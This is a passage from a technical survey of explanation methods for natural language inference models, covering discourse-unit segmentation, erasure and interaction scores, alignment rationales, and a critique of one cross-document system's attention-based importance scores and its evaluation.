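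By these rules, the premise above has four EDUs:

1. Although the forecast was good,
2. the pitch flooded overnight.
3. The referee decided to call off the match,
4. and the players went home.

"To call off the match" has its own verb, but it completes "decided", so it stays in unit 3. In the tree, unit 1 is a satellite of unit 2 in a concession relation. Units 3 and 4 are nuclei in a sequence. Units 1 and 2 together are a satellite of units 3 and 4 in a cause relation, though another analyst might call that relation background.

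Ranking units by their place in the tree can't replace scoring them, because a model may not use the text the way the tree describes it. For example, if the hypothesis were "The forecast was bad", the evidence for contradiction would be in unit 1, which is a satellite inside a satellite.

### How accurately software finds the boundaries

Segmenting thousands of premises by hand is impractical, so errors in automatic segmentation carry over into the explanation. In *Worth Their Weights*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) compared several kinds of discourse parser on RST-DT and on GUM, a multi-genre corpus that includes speech. Under its guidelines, GUM is segmented the same way as RST-DT. The scores below are F1 for the tokens that begin an EDU.

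| System | RST-DT | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Parser built on a 400-million-parameter encoder | 96.7 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, fine-tuned to write out the tree | 98.2 | 95.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, prompted with examples, output format enforced | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted with examples, output format not enforced | 66.3 | 60.2 |

The 98.2 is the highest score on RST-DT that Gessler and Zeldes know of. Prompting a large general model works much worse than fine-tuning a smaller one, although part of DeepSeek's gap comes from formatting. DeepSeek failed to produce a well-formed parse for 9 of the 38 RST-DT test documents, and Gessler and Zeldes scored malformed outputs as zero. In other languages, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 95.9 on German, 94.2 on Persian, 92.7 on Basque and 91.4 on Chinese. Gessler and Zeldes trained each system only once, so small differences may be noise.

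A much simpler program can come close. Sediqin and Argamon (2025), in *ESURF*, reported 95.8 on RST-DT for a classifier that looks only at the three tokens before a possible boundary and the six after it. Unlike Gessler and Zeldes, they assumed that the sentence boundaries were already known. They also reported the same 95.8 for a sample in which half the examples were boundaries. Most positions in running text are not boundaries, so the figure may overstate how well the program performs.

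Results across many corpora are lower. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition covering several languages and theories of discourse. The best system on texts without marked sentence boundaries had a mean F1 of 87.38, according to the winning team's announcement, AU-KBC Research Centre's *Achievement at DISRPT 2025*.

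An F1 of 98 means roughly two missed boundaries and two false ones in a premise of 100 EDUs. Each missed boundary merges two units, so neither gets its own score. The difficult boundaries are those that fall inside a sentence and have no punctuation before them. On RST-DT, the best fine-tuned generative models in Gessler and Zeldes's comparison found 97.0% to 97.9% of these, while the larger encoder-based parsers found about 93%.

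Software is far less reliable at predicting the rest of the tree. When Gessler and Zeldes required the extent, nucleus and relation of each larger unit to be correct, the best parser starting from raw RST-DT text scored only 55.1. An explanation that uses only EDU boundaries is therefore less exposed to parser errors than one that also uses relations. Neither corpus consists of NLI premises, however. Many SNLI captions are a single EDU, so the method is useful mainly for longer premises.

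### Adding up words or removing the whole unit

An experimenter can score an EDU or any other large unit U by adding up the scores of its words, or by removing all its words at once:

Sum(U) = Σ score(i), over the words i in U

Removal(U) = f(all words) − f(all words except those in U)

Negation shows how far these can differ. Suppose the premise is "The match was not cancelled, and the teams played until five", the hypothesis is "The match went ahead", and f is the probability of entailment. The numbers are invented.

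| Text removed from the premise | Probability of entailment | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | |
| "not" | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "cancelled" | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Any other single word of the first clause | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The whole first clause | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Removing the whole clause "The match was not cancelled" lowers the probability by only 0.05, because the fact that the teams played until five still supports the answer. The leave-one-out scores of the clause's words nevertheless add up to 0.80. The sum is high because deleting "not" leaves "The match was cancelled", which is evidence for the opposite answer. The sum therefore reflects how the model would respond to a different claim, and is weak evidence of how much the model relied on the original clause.

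*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) describes the general problem that a single word's score mixes the word's effect alone with its effect in combination with other words. In the example, the combined effects account for the whole difference between 0.05 and 0.80. Shapley values reduce the problem by averaging over many selections of words, but half of those selections contain "cancelled" without "not" or "not" without "cancelled".

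Jumelet and Zuidema also describe a score that keeps only the group of words and compares the model's output with its output for an empty baseline. If the model gave 0.85 for the first clause alone and 0.30 with no premise, the clause would score 0.55. This score can support a claim that the unit was enough for the label, and removing the unit can support a claim that it was needed, but the sum of the word scores can't support either claim.

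### Length and cost

Sums also favour long units, because small scores add up, while averages favour short ones. Each of the three units in this invented table ranks first under a different rule.

| Unit | Word scores | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 words | 0.02 each | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B, 10 words | One of 0.30, the rest zero | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| C, 2 words | 0.05 each | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

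Ranking units by the sum or average of their word scores fails to select unit B, which contains the one word that clearly mattered. Ranking by the highest word score would select it, but longer units are more likely to contain a high score by chance. Unsigned scores worsen the bias in sums because random errors can't cancel out.

Removing whole units still biases scores toward longer ones, since deleting more text usually changes the output more. To correct for this, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) divided the erasure scores in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* by the number of tokens changed. But a long span with one important phrase then gets a low score, which is the same problem that averaging has. They also compared human-chosen spans with random ones whose lengths came from the same distribution, which is a fairer test because length gives neither set an advantage.

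The main argument for larger units is that they require less computation. For a premise with 100 EDUs, leave-one-out needs 100 runs of the model, plus one on the full text. If the EDUs average ten words, leaving out one word at a time takes 1,000 runs instead of 100. Exact Shapley values for the 100 EDUs need the output for all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) subsets, which would take about 40 million billion years at a million runs a second. Estimating the values from 1,000 random orders takes about 100,000 runs, which is possible but still a lot of computation for a large model.

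Gradient methods avoid this problem, but they produce scores for individual tokens. To score an elementary discourse unit (EDU), one usually has to add or average its token scores.

### Which words the methods select

On inference data, attribution methods tend to give high scores to different words within the same phrase, which makes adding up word scores riskier. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, fine-tuned a small language model on e-SNLI and compared the four highest-scoring tokens under six methods: LIME and an approximation of Shapley values, plus plain and integrated gradients, each with and without a final multiplication by the input.

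For gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, about 10% of the selected tokens were punctuation. Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, whatever the label, so the model probably wasn't using full stops as evidence. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may roughly locate the evidence without finding the exact word. The other three methods selected types of words closer to the types people had marked.

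The methods also selected different words within short noun phrases such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 such phrases in which plain gradients, gradient times input, LIME and the Shapley method had all selected at least one token. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, gradient times input selected "the" or another determiner. Two explanations could therefore select the same phrase but share no words. Kamp and colleagues doubted that combining token scores into phrase scores made sense when the methods differed so much in which words they selected.

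A phrase counted as selected if it contained at least one selected token. An agreement score of 0.5 means that two methods selected no units in common, and 1 means that they selected exactly the same units. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases.

Most of that improvement may be chance, because two methods are more likely to select the same phrase than the same token by accident. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, but those figures assumed four selected tokens per pair. The agreement scores of 0.61 and 0.69 came from a rule that let the number of tokens vary and often selected more than four. When they shuffled each method's scores and applied the same rule, chance agreement across the six methods averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The methods therefore beat chance by about 0.03 with either unit, so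 phrases gave no gain over tokens. LIME and the Shapley method were an exception, agreeing at 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on phrases.

### Why an inference label needs pairs

Every unit so far has come from one sentence, but an inference label depends on how parts of the premise relate to parts of the hypothesis. In *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the premise "The president advised the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president", which the premise doesn't entail. A model that compares who does the advising in each sentence can label this pair correctly, while a model that matches identical words will probably predict "entailment". An extract that highlights "president", "advised" and "doctor" in both sentences is consistent with either model.

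Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that score tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Scores for pairs form a table with one entry for each combination. To fill it by erasure, an experimenter can measure whether removing one unit matters more when the other is present:

Interaction(i, j) = f(all) − f(all except i) − f(all except j) + f(all except i and j)

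For the earlier pair about the man who "inspects" a uniform and the man who is "sleeping", imagine two models with these probabilities of contradiction:

| Words removed | Model that needs both words | Model that treats them as separate cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "inspects" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "sleeping" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Each word has a leave-one-out score of 0.40 in both models, so the word scores can't distinguish them. The interaction is 0.40 in the first model and zero in the second. With real models, the margin between two logits is a safer target than the probability, because probabilities can't exceed 1, which can make two strong separate cues appear to interact.

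Testing pairs takes more model runs than testing single units, because each pair needs its own run with both units removed. A premise of 100 EDUs and a hypothesis of 3 make 300 pairs, and a premise of 1,000 words and a hypothesis of 30 make 30,000.

### Alignment rationales

Jiang and colleagues look for a small set of premise–hypothesis pairs that is enough to preserve the model's output. Their method works on models with co-attention, meaning attention between the words of the two sentences. It has four steps:

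1. Set up a grid Z with a row for each premise word and a column for each hypothesis word. Every entry zᵢⱼ is 1 if the model may use that pair and 0 if not.
2. Multiply the model's co-attention weights by Z, so that a zero stops the two words from exchanging information directly.
3. Find the grid that minimises λ₀L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. L₀ is the distance between the model's logits with and without the grid. L₁ is the number of pairs kept. L₂ counts the two-by-two blocks in the grid that contain exactly three ones.
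4. Read each rectangle of ones in the result as a pair of phrases.

The block count makes the result easier to read. If the grid links "driving" with both "walk" and "through", and "car" with "walk" but not "through", the block has three ones and incurs a penalty. Adding the missing link removes the penalty and pairs the phrase "car driving" with "walk through".

Trying every grid is impossible even for short sentences. One example from Jiang and colleagues has the premise "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis "People walk through a store". Counting full stops, there are 11 × 6 = 66 word pairs and 2⁶⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁹) possible grids. Jiang and colleagues instead treat each entry as a random variable that can take values from 0 to 1, adjust its distribution by gradient descent, and then set the entry to 0 or 1, whichever is more probable. They give L₁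 and L₂ little weight until the sampled grids preserve the label. In this example, the final grid links "People" with "Passengers", "walk through" with "car driving", and "store" with "street".

On SNLI, Jiang and colleagues' method kept about 6% of the word pairs for a BERT model. Selecting pairs by attention weight required 28% to keep the logits about as close to their original values, and selecting them by LIME score required 40%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method directly optimises such measures. They also tested each method's ranking of pairs by keeping more and more of the top pairs and adding up the changes in the logits, so lower totals were better. On BERT, their method's total was 0.43, compared with 0.52 for attention, but on a recurrent model it was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for attention.

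Better evidence came from changing the models' behaviour. The alignment rationales suggested that the models often matched identical words regardless of their roles, as in the president-and-doctor pair. Jiang and colleagues used a separate program to identify who did what to whom, and let the models align only words with the same role. Without retraining, BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high word overlap rose from 43% to 96%, and the recurrent model's rose from nearly 0% to 99%. These gains support the diagnosis for that kind of error, although they don't show that each rationale was right. On another kind of non-entailment pair, in which the hypothesis is a complete constituent of the premise, BERT's accuracy fell from 3.8% to 0.2%.

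In BERT, the grid covers only attention between premise words and hypothesis words, so information can still pass between the sentences through the marker tokens that BERT adds to the input. The hypothesis words also still reach the classifier, so a model that relied entirely on the hypothesis would give nearly the same output with an empty grid. In that case, an empty rationale would be the correct explanation.

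### Span interactions in SpanEx

An alignment rationale shows that two phrases are linked but not how they are related. Ray Choudhury and colleagues created SpanEx, a dataset of human explanations that specify the relation. Three people annotated each of its 7,071 examples, of which 3,865 come from SNLI and the rest from a fact-checking dataset.

The annotators linked a span in one text to a span in the other and labelled the relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a more general term). They did this at two levels. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the high-level links join "Two women" with "Two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The low-level links join the smallest spans that still have the relation, such as "running" and "walking". Software added links between identical words and labelled any unlinked span a "dangler".

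The correct label determined which links an annotator had to find:

| Label | Required links |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Every hypothesis word belongs to a span that restates or generalises a premise span |
| Contradiction | At least one pair of antonyms |
| Neutral | At least one hypothesis span that is more specific than its premise partner or has no partner |

Danglers can show that something is missing from the premise, which the e-SNLI marks couldn't. In the neutral pair about the shirtless man in white shorts, "running on the sidewalk" would be a dangler, meaning that the premise has no match for it. Like the e-SNLI marks, though, these annotations are evidence only about plausibility.

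The annotators often agreed on which phrases to link but not on where the phrases ended. All three marked exactly the same two spans in about a quarter of the distinct high-level SNLI links. The share rose to about 65% when Ray Choudhury and colleagues counted links as matching if each span shared at least one token with its counterpart. A faithfulness test that deletes exact spans would treat many of these near-matches as different explanations.

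Ray Choudhury and colleagues also extracted span pairs from models. They took the attention weights between the two texts from one head in the top layer and used a community detection algorithm to group strongly connected tokens. They then joined neighbouring tokens in each group into spans. The score of a span pair is the sum of the attention weights between its tokens, so it favours long spans, as other summed scores do. The spans can begin or end in the middle of a phrase, and the method doesn't label the relation between the paired spans. The extracted pairs were often sufficient for the label but not always comprehensive.

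Methods that delete one word at a time have trouble with hypotheses that contain many words the premise doesn't support. If a hypothesis contains five unsupported claims, deleting one leaves four, and the label stays neutral. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2023), in *Conditional Natural Language Inference*, found that such methods did poorly on pairs of medical claims, where annotators had marked 41% of the words as conditions that the other claim didn't support. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI usually have only a few unsupported words.

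Kim and colleagues avoided choosing fixed units by training a model on hypotheses cut at random points, so that it could compare any span with the premise. Each word's label is the average over the windows of one, three and six words that contain it. On MultiNLI, the model was 79.3% accurate, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary classifier. It can show which part of a hypothesis lacks support, but not which unit of the premise contradicts or entails a span, because it compares each span with the whole premise.

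## Discourse segments scored in a cross-document model

Elementary discourse units (EDUs) are most useful when the premise is long, because people can check a few clauses much faster than a thousand words. *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an inference system built around EDUs. The system takes a pair of news articles in different languages as the premise and a single sentence as the hypothesis. It returns one of the usual three labels, with a set of EDUs from the articles as the explanation. Yuan and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2025, and the October revision appeared at EMNLP, a language processing conference.

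They present the extraction as attribution, which would mean that the chosen EDUs contributed to the label. The system's equations give little reason to believe this, and none of the reported experiments tests it.

### The dataset and its human explanations

The dataset has 25,410 instances in 26 languages and covers 370 news events. The articles come from GlobeSumm, a collection for multilingual summarisation, and Yuan and colleagues translated its English articles into 25 other languages with DeepL. An average premise has about 1,420 tokens and 92 EDUs. For each pair of articles, GPT-4o wrote one hypothesis per label, along with its evidence.

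Three graduate students then checked the hypotheses and chose the EDUs that explained each label. The guidelines required the smallest set that was necessary and sufficient for the conclusion, with EDUs from both articles if the inference depended on both. This is stricter than the e-SNLI instructions, but it still concerns what a reader needs, since no model was involved. The guidelines have no separate rule for neutral hypotheses, so, as in e-SNLI, annotators could not mark missing information.

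In the May version, Yuan and colleagues reported agreement before and after the annotators discussed their differences:

| Measure | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| EDUs chosen by both annotators, divided by EDUs chosen by either | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Overlap of the chosen text | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Consistency of the explanations | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on labels beyond chance (Cohen's κ) | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

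The October version reports annotator agreement of 0.91 in its main text and 0.76 in its appendix. The lower figure is the better measure, because the higher one was calculated after the annotators had resolved their disagreements. It is still fairly high, perhaps because the EDU boundaries were fixed in advance, whereas SpanEx annotators could choose their own boundaries and often disagreed about them.

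The annotators read only English versions of the articles, while the model's input was in other languages. In one of the paper's examples, a Czech article places a mining accident in a "dolina" (valley), which looks like a translation error. The annotators' marks on the English text can't reflect such differences.

A classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 35.84, close to guessing. Hypothesis-only bias is therefore much weaker than in SNLI, and a model that does well must be using the articles somehow.

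### From two articles to a label

The Czech article and its Spanish partner are both about a fire at the Yanaquihua gold mine in Peru. According to the hypothesis, a short circuit caused the fire on a Saturday morning, 27 workers trapped in the tunnel died, and authorities and rescue teams went to the site. The label is entailment. Only the Czech article mentions the morning and only the Spanish one describes the workers as trapped, so neither article alone entails the hypothesis.

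The system processes the instance as follows:

1. **Parsing.** A multilingual parser splits each article into EDUs and joins them into a tree of rhetorical relations. One Czech EDU, in translation, is "It seems there was a short circuit, which caused a fire inside the tunnel," and the next is "said the regional government." The Spanish text also contains headlines for unrelated stories, including one about deaths at a bus stop in Texas, and these become EDUs too.
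2. **Encoding.** XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual language model, turns each EDU into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It does the same for the hypothesis. A larger span gets the average of the vectors of the two spans it joins.
3. **Graph building.** Each article becomes a graph whose nodes are its EDUs and larger spans. Edges run in both directions and carry the name of a rhetorical relation, such as cause or elaboration.
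4. **Fusion.** The system combines the two graphs and adds a "lexical" edge wherever a node in one article and a node in the other have vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8. One such edge joins the Czech EDU about the deaths of 27 workers to the Spanish "At least 27 people died in Peru".
5. **Attention.** Two layers update each node's vector using a weighted mixture of its neighbours' vectors.
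6. **Labelling.** The system averages the node vectors of the merged graph, attaches the hypothesis vector and passes the result to a small network that returns the label.
7. **Explaining.** A separate branch gives each node of the two unmerged graphs an importance score, compares the nodes with the hypothesis and decides which ones to extract.

In the attention layers, the new vector of node i is

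h′(i) = (1/|R|) Σᵣ αᵣ × (1/K) Σₖ Σⱼ βᵣₖ(i, j) × Wᵣₖ h(j)

Here r runs over the |R| kinds of relation, k over the K attention heads, and j over the neighbours of i under relation r. The learned weight αᵣ says how much relation r matters overall, and the matrix Wᵣₖ transforms the neighbour's vector. The attention weight β(i, j) is the share of node i's attention that goes to node j:

βᵣₖ(i, j) = exp(eᵣₖ(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(eᵣₖ(i, m))

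The layer computes e(i, j) from the vectors of nodes i and j, and m runs over all of i's neighbours under the same relation. A node's weights for its neighbours under one relation therefore add up to 1.

### What the importance score measures

The importance of node i adds up the attention that it receives from its neighbours in the first layer, averaged over that layer's four heads:

I(i) = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵣ Σⱼ βᵣₖ(j, i)

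If many neighbours take a large share of their new vectors from node i, its content has spread through the graph and might have affected the label. However, the score leaves out most of what happens between this first step and the label.

Yuan and colleagues compute importance in the separate article graphs, but the label comes from the merged graph. The importance scores therefore leave out attention along the edges between the articles. In the mine example, that excludes the edge between the two reports of 27 deaths, and two others that link the articles' accounts of the accident's location and the rescue effort. The system is designed to combine the articles, and it does so mainly through these edges.

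According to the appendix, the separate graphs also use only eight kinds of rhetorical relation, while the merged graph uses eighteen. One of the ten missing kinds is attribution, the relation between a statement and its source. A parser would normally use it to connect the Czech EDU about the short circuit to "said the regional government". The EDU states the cause of the fire, but without that edge it would have no neighbours and an importance of exactly zero, unless a lexical edge connected it to another EDU in the article. That would be odd enough that the code may well differ from the appendix.

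The importance formula also omits αᵣ. If training drives αᵣ close to zero for background relations, almost nothing passes along those edges, but a node that receives a lot of attention along them still gets full credit. The formula ignores the second attention layer and the residual connections, which carry a node's old vector forward regardless of its neighbours. Like other uses of raw attention, it is not computed for a particular output.

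The hypothesis doesn't affect the score either, because it isn't a node in the graph and the first layer computes its attention weights from the articles alone. Each premise comes with three hypotheses, one per label, and a trained system gives every EDU the same importance for all three.

The number of neighbours can matter more than the text. Here is an invented premise of four EDUs:

- A: "The match was called off."
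- B: "It had been due to start at noon."
- C: "The visitors had already arrived."
- D: "Tickets remain valid for the replay."

Suppose that B, C and D each have an elaboration edge to A and no other edges, ignoring the larger spans. Each has only one neighbour, so its attention to A is exp(e)/exp(e) = 1 whatever the EDUs mean, and A's importance is 3. B, C and D share A's attention, which adds up to 1.

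| EDU | Importance if A attends to its neighbours equally | Importance if A attends almost entirely to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.98 |

For the hypothesis "The match was not played", A is the right evidence, and the ranking looks sensible. For "Ticket holders lost their money", the right evidence is D, but A still scores at least three times as high. Training could not change this, because A's score depends only on the shape of the graph.

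The tree's shape comes from the parser, which makes mistakes. If the parser had attached the same EDUs in a chain, A to B to C to D, and each node divided its attention equally among its neighbors, then A and D would score 0.5 and B and C would score 1.5. EDU A would fall from first place to joint last without any change to the text or the model. In the earlier comparison of parsers, even the best one was far less reliable at predicting the tree than at finding EDU boundaries.

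Real graphs have larger spans and several kinds of relation, so few will look this simple. But grouping neighbours by relation leaves fewer in each group, so a node more often has only one neighbour to attend to. Dividing the importance score by the number of neighbours would reduce the bias, but it would not address the missing hypothesis or the missing edges.

### A classifier that imitates annotators

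The importance score doesn't choose the extract by itself. The system multiplies each node's vector by its importance, and then uses attention again to compare these weighted vectors with the hypothesis:

O = softmax(h_hyp H′ᵀ / √d) H′

The rows of H′ are the weighted node vectors, h_hyp is the hypothesis vector and d is its length. This is the first step that uses the hypothesis, so the extract can differ between the three hypotheses even though the importance scores can't. By this formula, O is a single vector summarising the whole premise, although the paper's next equation gives each node its own O. A small network then takes a node's weighted vector and this summary as input and outputs the probability that the node belongs in the explanation.

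That network is trained to assign a high probability to the EDUs the annotators selected and a low one to the rest. It can learn to override the importance scores, since multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Yuan and colleagues do not report results for a version trained with every importance set to 1, which would show whether the scores contribute anything.

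The label doesn't depend on the network's output, so replacing the trained network with one that picked EDUs at random would leave every label the same. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary film-review system, the selector also imitated people, but the predictor saw only the selected words.

The explanation branch doesn't receive the predicted label either. If the system wrongly answered "neutral" for the mine hypothesis, the branch would probably still extract the reports of the fire and the deaths, because annotators choose those segments to support the correct label. The reader would see good evidence for entailment next to the answer "neutral" but wouldn't learn why the system made the error.

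### The reported evidence

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing the extracted text with reference explanations. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, scores two texts by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. On their own dataset, their system scored 0.34, compared with 0.30 for *R2F* (2022), an earlier system for long premises. On DocNLI, a dataset of more than a million document-level examples, their system scored 0.50 and R2F scored 0.37. The reference explanations for DocNLI came from the R2F project.

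These figures measure only plausibility, and rather bluntly. The annotators chose from a numbered list of EDUs, so it would be simpler to count the EDUs that both they and the system chose. ROUGE-L gives some credit for shared words such as "the", even if the two extracts come from different parts of the articles.

The paper's other evidence comes from retraining the system with parts removed. The table gives macro F1 for the labels. The English test set is a translation of the cross-lingual one.

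| Version | Cross-lingual test set | English test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.95 | 70.68 |
| Without the explanation part | 65.86 | 68.79 |
| Without the graph part | 51.37 | 61.71 |
| Without either | 48.70 | 50.67 |

Removing the explanation part lowered the score by 3.09 points on the cross-lingual set and 1.89 on the English set. The paper's text gives 1.89 for both, which must be an error.

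The exact figures call for some caution. Macro F1 can't exceed the average of macro precision and macro recall, but the same results table gives the language model Qwen3-8B an F1 of 59.86 with a precision of 60.34 and a recall of 56.29, which average only 58.3. The rows for the full system and its reduced versions pass this check. However, each version has only one reported score, and with 1,605 test instances, a score near 69% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. The 1.89-point difference could be chance, while the 3.09-point difference is less likely to be.

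If the gain is real, it comes from training with the explanation loss, which has a fifth of the weight in the training objective. This loss can train the shared parts of the system to recognize which clauses people find relevant, which leads to better vectors and therefore better labels. But the label still comes from the average of every node in the merged graph, so a system can become more accurate through this training without relying on the EDUs it extracts.

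An erasure test would address the question directly. The experimenter would remove the extracted EDUs from the merged graph and measure how far the probability of the label the system returned falls. The experimenter should compare this fall with the fall from removing other sets of EDUs from the same articles, matched for number, length and number of neighbours. Without matching for neighbours, a large fall might only mean that the extract contained well-connected nodes. A second run would keep only the extract, to check whether it was enough to produce the same label.

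The test would take little compute, because the system encodes each EDU separately and its vector can be stored. The experimenter would only have to recalculate the averages for larger spans that contained a removed EDU and rerun the small graph layers. It is harder to decide whether to parse the shortened articles again. A new parse could change the edges between the remaining EDUs, so the fall in probability would partly reflect a different tree. Keeping the old tree avoids this but leaves gaps that never occurred in training.

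If removing the extract lowered the probability no more than removing a matched set, the explanation would be unfaithful, however well it agreed with the annotators. The importance scores need a separate test because they might do better or worse than the classifier's final choice.

### Whether attention over a document follows its discourse

Removing the graph part lowered macro F1 by 17.58 points on the cross-lingual set and 8.97 on the English one. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for using a discourse parser, but an earlier study gives a reason to be careful about that step.

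Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, examined a document classifier by Liu and Lapata. The classifier learned a tree over each document's sentences through its attention weights, without a parser and with training only in document classification. Liu and Lapata had reported that this structured attention improved accuracy, and the trees looked somewhat like discourse trees. Ferracane and colleagues trained the model four times on each of five tasks, with different random starting weights.

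Attention between sentences helped on only one of the five tasks, judging the writing quality of science articles matched for topic. On congressional debates, average accuracy was 77.8% with it and 81.4% without it. The learned trees were mostly shallow. In many of them, one sentence near the beginning or end was the root, and every other sentence attached directly to it. Such trees, which Ferracane and colleagues called vacuous, made up 73% of the trees for restaurant and business reviews and all of the trees for a sentence-ordering task.

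The root sentences tended to contain words that revealed the answer. In the debates, where the task was to predict the speaker's vote, words typical of root sentences included "oppose" and "thank". The attention had found useful sentences because of their vocabulary rather than their role in the discourse.

Changes to the model made the trees deeper without making them much like real discourse trees. The next table compares trees for the writing-quality task with those from a discourse parser.

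| Trees | Average height | Sentences with nothing attached to them | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the original design | 4.0 | 93% | 14% |
| Learned after the most successful changes | 9.6 | 81% | 3% |
| Produced by a discourse parser | 25.1 | 57% | 0% |

This failure can't happen in Yuan and colleagues' system, because its trees come from a parser. But even when a tree is correct, the model may not use its structure. The attention layers could still favour EDUs with telling words, and the cross-document edges depend on vector similarity, not discourse.

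The large drop without the graph component has other possible explanations. Removing it presumably takes away the rhetorical relations, the edges between articles and the attention layers all at once. Input length may also matter. The system encodes one EDU at a time, so it processes the whole premise, while the DocNLI baseline was limited to 512 tokens of an input that averages more than 1,400. If the version without the graph had a similar limit, part of the drop would come from missing text.

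A better control would keep every node and the number of edges but connect the nodes at random, or shuffle the names of the relations. If accuracy hardly changed, the discourse structure would be contributing little to predicting the labels. Each version would need several training runs, because scores can vary between runs of the same model. In Ferracane and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between such runs ranged from about 0.2 to 2.9 points, and the upper end is close to the whole gain that Yuan and colleagues report from adding explanations.

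### Other ways to choose evidence in long premises

Other systems use the hypothesis to select evidence from the start, and some use that evidence to produce the label. *R2F* breaks a document-level problem into sentence-level ones. For each sentence of the hypothesis, it retrieves evidence sentences from the premise and reads them to judge whether the hypothesis sentence is credible. It then combines these judgements into one label. If the reading step receives only the retrieved sentences, they are by construction enough to produce the label.

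The claim that the retrieved sentences were needed is weaker. The R2F paper reports that the system performs robustly across different retrieval methods. When those methods retrieve different sentences and the label stays the same, no single set was necessary. Like any extract, the retrieved sentences also don't show how the reading step used them.

*DocInfer* (Mathur, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) also builds a graph of the premise, but its edges represent shared topics, entities and concepts instead of rhetorical relations. The system first discards less relevant paragraphs, then selects the most important sentences for the given hypothesis. It learns this selection with REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries out choices and makes those that led to a high reward more likely. The selection also lets the system handle premises that exceed a language model's input limit, which implies that the discarded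 text doesn't reach that model. The extract is therefore more strongly connected to the label than one from a side branch, although discarded text may still have influenced which sentences the system kept.

ContractNLI, a 2021 dataset by Koreeda and Manning, uses whole non-disclosure agreements as premises. Annotators marked the sentences or list items that settled each hypothesis, and marked nothing if the contract didn't mention the matter. This represents missing evidence more accurately than requiring a set of segments in every case. Koreeda and Manning's model reads the hypothesis together with the contract and classifies each sentence or list item as evidence or not. It is trained on the annotators' marks, so a high score for finding evidence has the same limitation as the ROUGE-L scores above.

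## How erasure tests work and where they mislead

The erasure test, which Yuan and colleagues left out, is the usual way to check whether a label depended on an extract. It is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread, and most of the proposed fixes have their own problems.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard scores as part of a benchmark of seven datasets with human marks, including e-SNLI:

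comprehensiveness = f(all units) − f(all units except the extract)

sufficiency = f(all units) − f(the extract alone)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted from the full input, whether or not that label was correct. A good extract has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers f a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the extract lowers f very little. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

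The table gives both scores for the flooded match, using the invented probabilities from earlier. The hypothesis stays in place throughout.

| Extract | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 (match called off) | 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14 | 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 |
| Clause 2 (pitch flooded) | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 | 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 |
| Clauses 1 and 2 | 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 |
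| Clauses 2 and 3 | 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 | 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14 |

Clause 1 beats clause 2 on both scores. The top and bottom rows contain the same two numbers in opposite columns, because removing clause 1 and keeping only clauses 2 and 3 are the same experiment.

Most attribution methods score every token and leave the length of the extract open. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results:

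average comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σₖ [ f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except the top ones at length k) ]

The sum has six terms because it starts with an extract of length zero, which adds nothing to comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is averaged the same way. The scheme is coarse for short texts. The e-SNLI texts in the benchmark average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% both come to less than one token.

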